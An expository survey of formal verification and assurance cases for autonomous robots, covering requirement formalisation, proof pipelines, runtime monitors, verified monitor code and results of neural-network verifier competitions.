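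An Event-B model consists of contexts, which hold fixed facts such as the size of the grid, and machines, which describe how things change. An invariant is a statement about a machine that must remain true after every event. The software generates the proof obligations, proves as many as it can and leaves the rest to the user. The team's first machine produces a set of routes, and its main invariant is that no cell on any route contains an obstacle. The second machine refines the first by adding the agent that picks the shortest route. Refinement requires a proof that the more detailed machine does only what the simpler one allows, so the obstacle property also holds for the second machine.

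This proof also applies to large grids, because the prover never has to list the cells. It discharged most of the proof obligations automatically, and the team describe the others as relatively straightforward.

The team encoded six requirements in Event-B, but the proof does not establish all of them. *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, a later review of their work by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), lists four as part of a context, where they serve as axioms that the proof relies on. The other two are invariants, which state that routes avoid obstacles and that the rover takes the shortest route.

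A clear route also does not guarantee a safe trip, because the vision component may miss an obstacle or the wheels may leave the route. Obstacles are fixed in the model, so the proof does not cover a person who walks across the grid. Bourbouh and colleagues acknowledge that everything depends on the rover determining its position accurately, which they could not verify formally and which needs a physical test.

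### Four claims between a proof and a safety case

AdvoCATE generated the skeleton of the assurance case from the hazards, requirements and results, and the team extended it by hand. The goal for the battery hazard splits into two branches, one about the causes of the hazard and one about the requirements that address it. Goal G14, on the second branch, concerns R1. The Kind 2 result supports G14 only together with four claims.

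One claim is that the team formalised the requirement correctly. FRET can automatically check its own translation from restricted English into logic, but a person has to check that the restricted English matches the original requirement. The requirement for choosing a hot spot would be a good test for that reviewer. In English, the goal must be the hottest cell that the rover has not yet visited. The formula requires only that the goal be at least as hot as every unvisited cell, so a rover could satisfy it by returning forever to the hottest cell on the map, even after inspecting it. Another of the 28 requirements may rule this out.

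The assurance case must also justify trusting CoCoSim's results, which depend on its translation from Simulink to Lustre and on outside tools such as Kind 2. The team argued, for example, that the translation was correct, but such arguments fall short of the formal tool qualification that an aviation authority may require.

The claim that the designs agree relied most heavily on manual review. AdvoCATE, Simulink, Kind 2 and Event-B each had their own version of the rover, and people compared the versions by eye where no automatic check existed. They would have to repeat this after every change, and the design changed several times during the study.

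The last claim is that the result for R1 is valid in the design. This part of the argument lists what the proof depends on, including properties of other components and assumptions that the tools leave implicit. One assumption is that the navigation system and the interface run at similar speeds. If the interface ran much faster, it might act on an old plan.

None of the four claims is about a physical battery, so evidence that a worn battery in a cold building still delivers the expected charge would have to come from tests. The published diagram marks some goals as undeveloped, and the team call the whole case interim because they had no complete system. A reader can at least see what is missing, which would be difficult from the output of Kind 2 alone.

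The safety and formal methods experts had to work closely together to build the case, tracing the dependencies between tools and uncovering their hidden assumptions. Bourbouh and colleagues admit that they did much of this ad hoc. They also had to enter some results into AdvoCATE by hand. Denney and Pai, who developed AdvoCATE, had already connected it to a static analyser that produces machine-checkable certificates, according to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models*. That paper goes further and derives formal evidence from the claims in the argument.

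### The Curiosity rover without an argument

An earlier study by some of the same researchers used just as many methods but did not connect the results. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) added a decision-making software agent to a simulation of NASA's Mars rover. The agent patrols a set of waypoints, skips any with high radiation, and keeps the rover's arm and mast closed in strong wind.

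The team model-checked the agent's program and proved, for example, that after the agent sends the rover to waypoint A, it will eventually believe that the rover is there. A belief here is an entry in the agent's memory. They used the program verifier Dafny to prove that a model of the agent selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready. They used another model checker to show that every command to the arm eventually gets a reply. They also generated runtime monitors to check assumptions from the Dafny model during the simulation, for example that wind speed is never negative.

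The results are useful individually, but together they do not establish that the rover reaches waypoint A. The agent's belief depends on a message, and the message is accurate only if the software reports the movement correctly. An assurance case would need a claim for each of these links. Cardoso and colleagues left the linking to future work. They also assumed that the battery always had enough charge, so the hazard that the inspection rover study traced from start to finish did not arise.

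The Curiosity study went further in one respect. Its simulation ran with monitors that checked the models' assumptions, whereas Bourbouh and colleagues only suggested generating monitors from their requirements.

### The tools since 2021

FRET has changed the most. NASA's *FRET* page describes version 3.0, which is open source, generates test cases and looks for conflicts between requirements. *Requirements elicitation, analysis and verification using FRET and CoCoSim* (Katis, 2022) gives an example from an autopilot. Under one requirement, the autopilot moves from "transition" to "standby" when the pilot is in control. Under another, it moves from "transition" to "nominal" when the system is supported and the sensor data is good. Both conditions can be true at once, and then no program can satisfy both requirements. FRET can find such a conflict before anyone designs the program.

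Bourbouh and colleagues had also wanted FRET to support requirements with probabilities, and Mavridou and colleagues have since added this. A user can now require a response "with probability ≥ 0.9", for example. The number of sentence templates rose from 160 to 560, and the researchers tried the new version on 334 requirements from industry and the research literature. FRET still lacked quantifiers when Farrell and colleagues reviewed their experience in 2025.

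Better tools have not removed the manual work of formalising requirements. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, formalised 146 requirements for a robot that helps people to dress, all derived from a hazard analysis. Many overlapped, leaving 117 distinct FRET sentences. The work took ten weeks and included about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot, who had to settle what vague words meant. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions with the user became a probability of at least 0.9, a figure based on the expert's experience in the laboratory. Formalising the requirement makes this figure explicit, but somebody still has to justify allowing the robot to miss one possible collision in ten.

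The rover study led to a change in CoCoSim, which can now represent a component that nobody has implemented yet. There is still no automatic link from FRET to Event-B. *Paths to Heterogenous Verification* (Monahan, 2025) describes a later project in which researchers formalised 121 of 142 requirements for a lung ventilator in FRET and then modelled part of the system in Event-B by hand. The Event-B software proved all 79 proof obligations automatically. But most of the basic requirements were built into the model's behaviour, so there was no separate property to prove. For those requirements, the evidence is that someone built the model to follow them.

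Denney and Pai (2018), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, report using AdvoCATE for safety assurance on real projects with unmanned aircraft. AdvoCATE's developers have since turned to assurance cases that change during a system's life. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) contrasts these with traditional cases, which engineers write to get a system approved and do not expect to update often.

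### Four experts and an invented rover

One worked example is enough to show that results from these tools can go into a single assurance case, and it gives other researchers something to inspect and criticise. It also produced a clear negative result, because the proof stopped at 4×4 cells. It is much weaker evidence of how the approach would work in an ordinary engineering company.

All four people who did the work were experts in formal methods. The paper does not report how many hours they spent or compare their method with one that takes less work. No independent assessor judged the finished case. The robotics expert was also the authority on what the rover was supposed to do, and helped to formalise the requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues kept these jobs more separate. Two researchers wrote the FRET sentences, and an expert on the robot and an expert on FRET checked every one.

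Because the rover was hypothetical, the team could redesign it to suit the tools. They replaced map coordinates with numbered cells, added outputs that the proofs needed and rearranged the component hierarchy. They therefore recommend choosing verification tools early, which is sensible but doesn't help when the design is already finished. Farrell and colleagues later worked with an industrial partner's Simulink model of an aircraft engine controller. They struggled to produce contracts and attach them to the model, apparently because it was so large. They believe the tool has since improved.

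The study also involved no hardware. In another project, some of the same researchers wrote requirements for a robotic arm that grasps spent rocket stages, and ran monitors both in simulation and on a physical test bed. Monahan reports that two requirements held in simulation but failed on the test bed because of hardware limitations. One required the arm to pull its target between 0.3 and 0.5 metres, and the other required it to apply a force of 180 newtons after contact.

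## Case studies of automated evidence: from requirements to proof to monitors in operation

The inspection rover needed a manual comparison of models after every design change. If engineers skip that comparison, an old proof stays attached to a claim it no longer supports. The diagram shows no warning, because the proof is still correct for the earlier design. Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi cite a study of assurance practice by Nair and colleagues, who found that engineers mostly track the effects of changes by hand.

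### A pipeline from requirement to evidence

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of York pipeline that re-runs proofs and replaces old results in the assurance case. It starts from a model in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software. The model represents each part of the software as a state machine, with named states and transitions between them. The diagrams have an exact mathematical meaning, so a program called RoboTool can translate them for several verifiers.

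In one of the team's examples, a robot searches for dangerous gas and drops a flag when it finds some. An engineer first rewrites the requirement using a template in Kapture. "If a dangerous gas is detected, the robot shall flag" becomes "When stop occurs, flag shall also be seen", where "stop" and "flag" are events in the model. The gas-analysis software sends "stop" after it classifies the gas as dangerous, so the proof of this rewritten requirement covers the robot's response but not the classification.

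A program then fills in a second template to turn the sentence into a formal assertion, and RoboTool passes the assertion to one of three verifiers. FDR is a model checker that compares the sequences of events two models can produce, and PRISM is a model checker for probabilities. Isabelle is a theorem prover, which the team use when a model contains real numbers or has too many states for FDR.

Finally, another program follows a link from the requirement to its claim in the assurance case and replaces the old evidence with the new result. It inserts failures as well as passes, so if a change breaks a requirement, the failure is visible in the assurance case.

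The team tried the pipeline on four robots with 12 requirements in total:

| Robot | Requirements | Verifier | States in the diagram | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery robot | 3 | PRISM | 8 | The battery lasts more than eight moves on average |
| Paint-spraying robot | 4 | FDR | 7 | The voltage set point goes to zero when the power supply is off |
| Underwater vehicle | 1 | Isabelle | 5 | The safety supervisor never gets stuck |
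| Robot that unscrews laptop screens | 4 | FDR | 25 | The planning software can reach the state in which it makes a plan |

All the results that Yan and colleagues report are passes. Small diagrams can still produce large searches. For the mail robot, PRISM examined 643,972 states in about 40 seconds for each of eight offices. The pipeline's own steps took less than 0.7 seconds per robot.

Rewriting a requirement for Kapture takes an engineer 5 to 10 minutes. The team estimate that this saves 3 to 10 minutes of writing the assertion by hand and one or two minutes of updating the assurance case. On these figures, an expert in the verifier's language gains little the first time. The team benefit mainly when the design changes, because they can re-run every check without rewriting anything. If a check fails, an engineer has to open the verifier to find the counterexample, because the pipeline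 records only the failure. The team still add Isabelle results to the assurance case by hand.

A test of the translation compared the generated assertions with ones written by hand in earlier studies of three of the robots, and the outcomes agreed in every case. Their agreement is weak evidence if most of the outcomes were passes, since two assertions with different meanings can both pass. Running both sets on models with deliberate faults would have been a harder test.

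### What the passed checks mean

The mail robot's requirements are much weaker than the claim they support, which is that the robot delivers the mail. One requires the probability of running out of charge at any given office to be below 0.5. A robot that almost always runs out of charge would still meet this requirement if it were equally likely to do so at each of the eight offices, because the probability at each would be about 0.125. Another requires the battery to last more than eight moves on average, although it holds 20 units and each move uses one. The third requires only that at least one possible run avoids getting stuck. The pipeline links all three results to the right claims, but it cannot check whether the results are enough to support them.

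The paint-spraying robot charges its paint to a high voltage, and a spark could start a fire. FDR checks the power-supply requirement by comparing traces, which are finite records of events. The model passes if the specification allows every trace the model can produce. A controller that freezes when the supply fails produces no more events, so it passes even though it never sets the voltage to zero. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in a closely related template. None of the 12 requirements uses their deadline template, which would catch the frozen controller because it does not let time run past the deadline without the required event.

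A correct set point in the software does not guarantee safety, because the fire risk depends on the actual voltage. For the same kind of controller, *Safety assurance of an industrial robotic control system using hardware/software co-verification* (2021) connects a RoboChart model of the software to a Simulink model of the hardware, so that engineers can combine results about each to establish a property of the whole system.

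Model checking also limits the values a proof covers. RoboStar, the York group behind RoboChart, explains in one example that RoboTool reduces the natural numbers to 0 and 1 so that the search can finish. Such a check would miss a fault that appears only when a counter reaches 2.

### A patrol robot in a nuclear store

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes three phases for keeping an assurance case up to date for as long as a system is in use. The team, from the University of Manchester and the engineering company Amentum, call this continuous assurance. Before deployment, verifiers supply evidence for the assurance case. In operation, monitors check its assumptions and reopen a goal if an assumption fails. After an update, engineers use labels on the goals to decide which evidence to replace first.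 So far the team have built only the first, design-time phase.

One case study uses a ground robot that patrols four waypoints in a nuclear store and measures the radiation at each. A safety controller, or "wrapper", sits between the navigation software and the motors. In Patrol mode, the robot travels at full speed. If radiation passes a first threshold, the wrapper switches to Caution mode, slows the robot and ignores commands from the operator. Above a second threshold, it switches to Emergency Retrieval mode, and the robot stops until someone recovers it.

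The team used RoboChart and FDR for logical properties, such as visiting the waypoints in order and setting the right speed for each radiation reading. Their printed results show that the wrapper cannot deadlock and always responds in the same way to the same sequence of events. They used PRISM for 17 further properties, most about probabilities or expected totals. In the PRISM model, each move carries a 1% risk of entering a forbidden zone, and each radiation reading has an 8% chance of being at warning level and a 2% chance of being critical.

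If the wrapper always reacts before the next move, these inputs imply that the robot completes 90.4% of its patrols, enters a forbidden zone in 3.8% and stops in emergency mode in 5.8%. In the published model, however, the robot's next move and the wrapper's emergency stop are both possible after a critical reading, and PRISM gives them equal chances in this type of model. The robot therefore keeps moving after half of the critical readings that should stop it. This error makes the robot less safe but raises its success rate to 93.2%.

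One of the formulas doesn't match the property stated in English, which is that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The formula instead requires every patrol to reach a state with both warning-level radiation and Caution mode. About 63% of patrols finish without encountering any raised radiation, so the formula is false even if the wrapper works perfectly.

The model also leaves the battery rule untested. The robot starts with a full charge, uses 20% on each full-speed move and should abandon the patrol if it has less than 30% left. It always has at least 40% before its last move, so the rule never applies.

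Problems like the late reaction appear only when the navigation software and the wrapper run together. In *Model-driven assurance for robotic controllers*, Rafiq, Bishop and Watson (2026) checked the mission and safety logic of a tunnel inspection robot separately and then together. Their models cover 29 behaviours related to the mission and to hazards such as gas, flooding and unstable slopes.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also wrote a plugin that turns PRISM results into an argument for AdvoCATE. Whenever someone saves the properties file, the plugin runs PRISM and regenerates the argument, with one subgoal for each property. The team link results from RoboChart by hand, and they manually add the labels for the later phases after the plugin has generated the argument.

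The plugin updates the results in the argument only when someone saves the file of properties. If an engineer changes the model of the robot but not the properties, the old results stay in the argument, so part of the original problem remains. The top goal of the generated argument is only that the listed properties hold, and people still have to argue that a robot with those properties is safe.

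### Recording which tool supports which claim

Both of these pipelines depend on particular modelling languages, whereas the Evidential Tool Bus can run any tool for which someone writes a small connecting program. In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) applied it to a car that parks itself, writing the assurance argument as rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. For example, one rule takes claims about the parking system's requirements, its components and the system as a whole, and derives the claim that the system is safe. At the bottom of the argument, a rule calls a tool and stores the files it produces.

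The Tool Bus can use the rules to work out what a change affects. If the requirements change, it re-runs the goals that use them directly, then re-runs goals further along only if those results differ from before. Tools can also run on different companies' computers, which suits a car whose parts come from several suppliers.

The Tool Bus can establish a claim without evidence that the car is safe. The only tool that Sorokin and colleagues demonstrate searches for simulated situations in which the parking system fails. The Tool Bus stores the resulting list of failures as evidence for a claim that contributes to "the parking system is safe". The rule records only that the search took place, so somebody still has to read the results. The team acknowledge that they did not establish whether individual claims were valid or whether the search had missed other failures.

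The connecting programs can also contain errors. In the published example, the program reads the car's specification and its permitted operating conditions from the same file, though they should come from two separate files.

DesCert, a project by SRI International, Honeywell and the University of Washington, put more emphasis on what the evidence means. It was part of a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to speed up software certification. The team produced evidence at every stage of development and stored it in a shared database with a fixed vocabulary (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, *DesCert*, 2022). Their test case was a fail-safe module for ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot.

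One technique attaches a physical meaning to each number in the program, so that a tool can report an error if a programmer uses air speed where the design calls for ground speed. Ordinary type checking would miss this because both are just numbers. Shankar and colleagues also propose judging an assurance case by how easily a sceptical reviewer can find its flaws. By that standard, a database of results is useful only if the reviewer can quickly see what each one means.

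### Handing over to a checked backup

The simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets engineers use a controller that nobody can verify, such as a large neural network. It pairs that controller with a simple, verified backup, the kind that a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal recommended. A decision module switches to the backup when the machine is about to leave the set of states from which the backup can keep it safe. The safety argument can then rely on the backup and the decision module, so the main controller can be as complicated as its designers like.

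The switching decision is the weak point. In the earlier braking example, the vehicle travels at 10 m/s, the backup brakes at 5 m/s², and the decision module checks the situation every half second. If the module's calculation holds speed constant until the next check, the switching threshold is 15 metres, as before. But if the advanced controller can accelerate at 2 m/s², the vehicle can cover 5.25 metres before the next check and reach 11 m/s, from which braking takes another 12.1 metres. The safe threshold is therefore 17.35 metres. With 16 metres left, a module using the 15-metre threshold leaves the advanced controller in charge, and the vehicle can hit the obstacle at about 3.7 m/s.

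A proof can establish the right threshold, but the module also needs the distance to the obstacle. If a neural network supplies that distance, the safety argument still depends on a learned component. Adding a margin for sensor error helps but causes more unnecessary stops, and if the margin is too large, the backup does most of the driving.

The backup also needs a safe action to take, and stopping is not always safe. Ryan (2024) describes an inspection drone in an underground mine that automatically returns home if it loses contact with its pilot. Letting a drone crash in an empty area might be an acceptable last resort above ground, but in a mine a damaged battery could ignite methane or coal dust. The nuclear patrol robot stops where it is when it finds critical radiation, so its electronics keep absorbing radiation and someone has to retrieve it from the most dangerous part of the store.

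Verifying only part of this arrangement can leave an important property unproven. The underwater vehicle in the York study has a supervisor called the Last Response Engine, which enforces safety limits to prevent collisions. The Isabelle proof shows that the supervisor never gets stuck, but not that it acts in time.

### Proving the monitor's code

The switching test is software, as is any runtime monitor. Li, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) demonstrate that RoboTool can generate robot code from a RoboChart model, which avoids mistakes in hand translation, but a code generator can also have bugs. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem for Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers.

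A Copilot monitor describes how to calculate conditions from streams of sensor data, and the Copilot compiler turns it into a C program. In one example, a thermostat averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating on if the average is below 18°C and off if it is above 21°C. Copilot treats the temperatures as an endless stream, while the C program stores only five and overwrites the oldest at each step. CopilotVerifier proves that the monitor and the C program always give the same commands.

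It does this by bisimulation, which means matching the two programs step by step. The proof must first show that the five memory slots start with the same values as the first five positions in the stream, which are all 19.5. It must then show that, from any pair of matching states, one step with the same new temperature produces the same commands and another pair of matching states. By induction, the programs match at every step. For example, if the first reading is 38.2°C, the average in both rises to 23.2°C and both turn the heating off. After a second reading of 5.9°C, the average is 20.5°C and neither issues a command.

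The verifier uses symbols instead of specific temperatures, so the proof covers every possible reading. It generates 49 small claims for the thermostat, 30 of which are that the C program stays within its allotted memory. An automatic solver checks each claim.

CopilotVerifier repeats this proof for each monitor rather than proving the compiler correct in general. Vélus, a compiler for the language Lustre, has a general proof, but such projects usually take several people several years. Scott and colleagues finished CopilotVerifier in just under a year by building on existing tools. The verifier has 1,854 lines of code, and they added 871 lines to another Copilot library. Proving each monitor separately also suits a design that keeps changing, because engineers can generate a new proof with each new version of the code.

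Scott and colleagues list eight bugs that the work uncovered in Copilot: two that made memory access unsafe, four that produced incorrect C code, and two in which the C program calculated something different from the monitor. In one of these, the function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 for zero instead of 0. Copilot's developers have fixed all eight. They already used randomised testing, but Scott and colleagues think it would probably have missed some of the memory bugs.

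Monitors verified in this way have flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team supported their use with the proofs and with randomised tests for crashes, memory use and running time.

The proof still relies on several unproved parts. The verifier uses the compiler Clang to translate the C program into a simpler form, and a tool called Crucible to work out what that form means. A bug in either could invalidate the proof, as could an error in the library that defines the meaning of a Copilot monitor. Clang runs with its optimisations switched off during the proof, so engineers who switch them on for the final program have to trust that Clang optimises it correctly.

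The proof also does not cover the monitor's response. When the thermostat's average passes 21°C, the monitor calls a function written by someone else, and the verifier assumes that this function does not interfere with the monitor's memory. The verifier also accepts users' own assumptions without checking them, for example that a sensor value never reaches the largest number the computer can store.

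The verifier is also limited in how it handles floating-point arithmetic. By default, it checks that the Copilot program and the C code apply the same operations in the same order, without working out what the operations do. This is enough to show that the two programs agree. Scott and colleagues verified a monitor that warns when a drone comes too close to another aircraft, and the solver needed less than a second. The proof establishes that the C code follows the Copilot formula, but somebody has to justify the formula and its distance limits separately. Similarly, verifying a decision module written in Copilot would show that the code applies the 17.35-metre threshold as written, but not that 17.35 metres is the right threshold.

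### Case studies by the tools' own developers

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who built the tools they were testing, which matters less for some findings than for others. The eight Copilot bugs are convincing because each has a public report that other programmers can inspect, and the faults were in a compiler that NASA was already using. RoboStar's *Chemical detector* is similarly useful because it records the mistakes that the developers found in their first model of a gas-detecting robot and how they revised it over two further versions.

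The evidence about effort is weaker. The York team's figures of 5 to 10 minutes per requirement come from their own experience with a language their university developed. An engineer new to RoboChart would need longer and might choose the wrong template. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their models are smaller than industrial ones. They also took most of the models and requirements from earlier studies that had already validated them. This was a reasonable way to avoid errors in the examples, but it gave the pipeline few chances to find a fault.

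None of these studies measured how well automation prevents outdated evidence, the problem that motivated most of them. A direct test would give two groups of engineers the same assurance case and design changes, let only one group use the pipeline, and count the outdated results that each group missed. The engineers would have to come from outside the development team, and some of the changes would have to break a requirement.

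## Benchmark tests of verifiers for neural networks

Competitions test tools more strictly than case studies by a tool's own developers, because the organisers run every tool on the same problems and publish its failures as well as its successes. Several competitions cover neural networks, the parts of an autonomous system that are hardest to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed in the latest round of the main annual contest.

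### What a verifier checks

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as distances or pixel values, into another, such as a score for each possible label. A verification problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a safe set of outputs. The verifier must either prove that every input in the region produces an output in the safe set or find an input that does not.

The best-known benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate its lookup tables. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which describe where an intruding aircraft is and how both aircraft are moving. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score when the intruder is directly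 ahead and flying towards the aircraft. A network could satisfy this and still advise a turn in the wrong direction, so engineers need other properties.

The other common kind of property is local robustness. It requires the network to keep the same label for a correctly labelled image when each pixel value changes by at most a small amount ε. In one of the competition's benchmarks, ε is 1/255, which is a single step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Each can go up a step, go down a step or stay the same, so there are up to 3³⁰⁷² digital images within ε of the original, far too many to test one by one.

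### Bounding a very small network

A simple example is a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A ReLU turns negative inputs into zero, so y is the absolute value of x and cannot exceed 1. A verifier has to derive this bound from the formula.

The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of each quantity separately. If x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both ReLUs to output 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

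Linear relaxation keeps track of the connection through x. For an input z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from 0 at z = −1 to 1 at z = 1, which is (z + 1)/2. This gives two inequalities:

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the verifier adds them, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1, as required.

Splitting the region at x = 0 also works, even with plain intervals. When x is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU outputs zero and the first at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the roles are reversed, so the bound is 1 in both halves.

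Linear relaxation can be less accurate than this. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) in two separate units, for x between −1 and 1, and subtracts one from the other, so that the output is always 0. To bound the output from above, the verifier needs a line above the first ReLU and a line below the second. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU(x), so the upper bound is (x + 1)/2 − αx. The best choice, α = 1/2, gives a bound of 1/2, although the true maximum is 0. Some verifiers search automatically for the best slopes, but no slope gives a bound below 1/2. Splitting the input range at x = 0 gives the exact maximum, because each ReLU is linear on either side and needs no approximation.

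### Branch and bound

The leading verifiers use a method called branch and bound. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole input region. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It can halve the range of one input, or assume that a ReLU's input is positive in one branch and negative in the other. It repeats this process until it has proved every branch or found a counterexample.

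Running time grows quickly because each round of splitting can double the number of branches, so twenty rounds can produce more than a million. Splitting the inputs works well for ACAS Xu, which has only five, but halving the range of each of an image's 3,072 pixel values once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on ReLUs, and only on those whose input can be either positive or negative within the region. There are usually more of these when the network or ε is larger. Better bounds reduce the number of splits, but the problem is NP-complete, so any method will probably be too slow on some networks.

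One of the competition's organisers, Konstantin Kaulen, tested the verifier α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness properties and ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or 5%. Those failed attempts would take about 35 days if run one after another. Widening one of the networks raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4% but more than doubled its timeouts, from 658 to 1,433 out of 10,000.

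Robustness to larger changes also came with low accuracy. With ε at 8/255, the narrower network labelled only 57% of test images correctly, too few for a task such as pedestrian detection, and α,β-CROWN could prove it both correct and robust on 35%.

### The 2026 competition

The main track had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 problems. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer and got nothing for returning no answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. Ladner and colleagues then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

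| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Share solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78.2% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 59.0% | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 52.7% | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 60.7% | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 49.7% | 0 |
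| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 46.0% | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 46.2% | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 40.9% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 16.6% | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 7.5% | 955 |

A verifier can solve a problem by proving the property or by finding a counterexample that shows it is false, and more than a third of α,β-CROWN's solutions were counterexamples. The overall share of problems solved is also weighted towards easy cases. Almost a third of the problems came from a single benchmark on classifying sentences, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). α,β-CROWN solved all of these problems and 91% of the rest. SuperSimple, which Kaulen designed as a basic tool for comparison, solved nearly half of all the problems without any branch and bound.

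Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It finished well ahead of several tools that research groups had developed over many years, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. If AI can produce competitive verifiers this quickly, there will be many more of them, and users will need a way to trust their results without reading the code.

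The count of wrong answers includes invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. A late bug in Agate corrupted its counterexamples and accounts for at least part of its total. The count can also miss false proofs. Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers can mark a proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

The 2025 round had seven ranked tools and 16 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN also won that round, solving 2,575 problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The increase to 3,164 is a poor measure of progress because the benchmarks changed, and the organisers of both rounds suggest adding a fixed set for year-on-year comparison. Counts of wrong answers are also hard to compare. NeuralSAT's rose from 5 to 94, although both reports list the same version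 of the tool. If those entries are accurate, new problems and stricter rules for counterexamples probably explain the rise.

### Which networks the tools can handle

Progress is clearest on the ACAS Xu benchmark. In the original study, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds. The property was false in 47 of the 186 problems, so about a quarter of these fast results are faults found rather than proofs.

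The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some of these allow only a single pixel to change. The same tool proved 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the benchmark's designers had also removed the properties that a basic method could prove.

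Results were worse for classifiers of German road signs. Across three classifiers, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of 45 robustness properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine. Two of the three classifiers were more than 95% accurate on ordinary test images. A classifier can therefore be accurate in a test and still not be robust close to most of the images that the researchers selected.

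### Networks inside control loops

In VNN-COMP, verifiers check one run of a network at a time, but a controller's output changes the situation it faces next. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion competition on this problem. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. The organisers deliberately do not rank the tools.

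One benchmark is a cruise controller, a network with five layers of 20 neurons each. The controlled car starts 79 to 100 metres behind another car, which then slows down. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car covers in 1.4 seconds, which totals 52 metres at 30 m/s. The controller acts every tenth of a second, so the verifier must follow both cars through 50 decisions.

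To do this, the tools calculate a set at each step that includes every reachable state, and start the next step from that set, so any overestimate carries over. If each step made the set 10% wider than necessary, it would be 117 times too wide after 50 steps and would almost certainly cause a false alarm. The tools limit this growth by tracking how variables depend on each other, much as linear relaxation does within a single network.

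Another benchmark uses a system related to ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. The system has nine networks, one for each advisory it may have issued a second earlier, so the verifier also has to account for switches between networks. The pilot's response varies too, since each advisory allows a choice of accelerations.

Sasaki and colleagues also note that immrax models the controller as acting continuously instead of at intervals. Its results therefore apply to a slightly different system, which is one good reason not to rank the tools. Small networks and narrow starting conditions make the benchmarks easier for all the tools. In the cruise-control benchmark, for example, each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 m/s.

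### Hidden counterexamples

False proofs in VNN-COMP are hard to catch when no tool can find a counterexample. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for the entire vision-transformer benchmark, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties in the same benchmark, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's result may be right, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The benchmark's designers had also filtered out properties with easily found counterexamples, so other tools have little chance of exposing a mistake.

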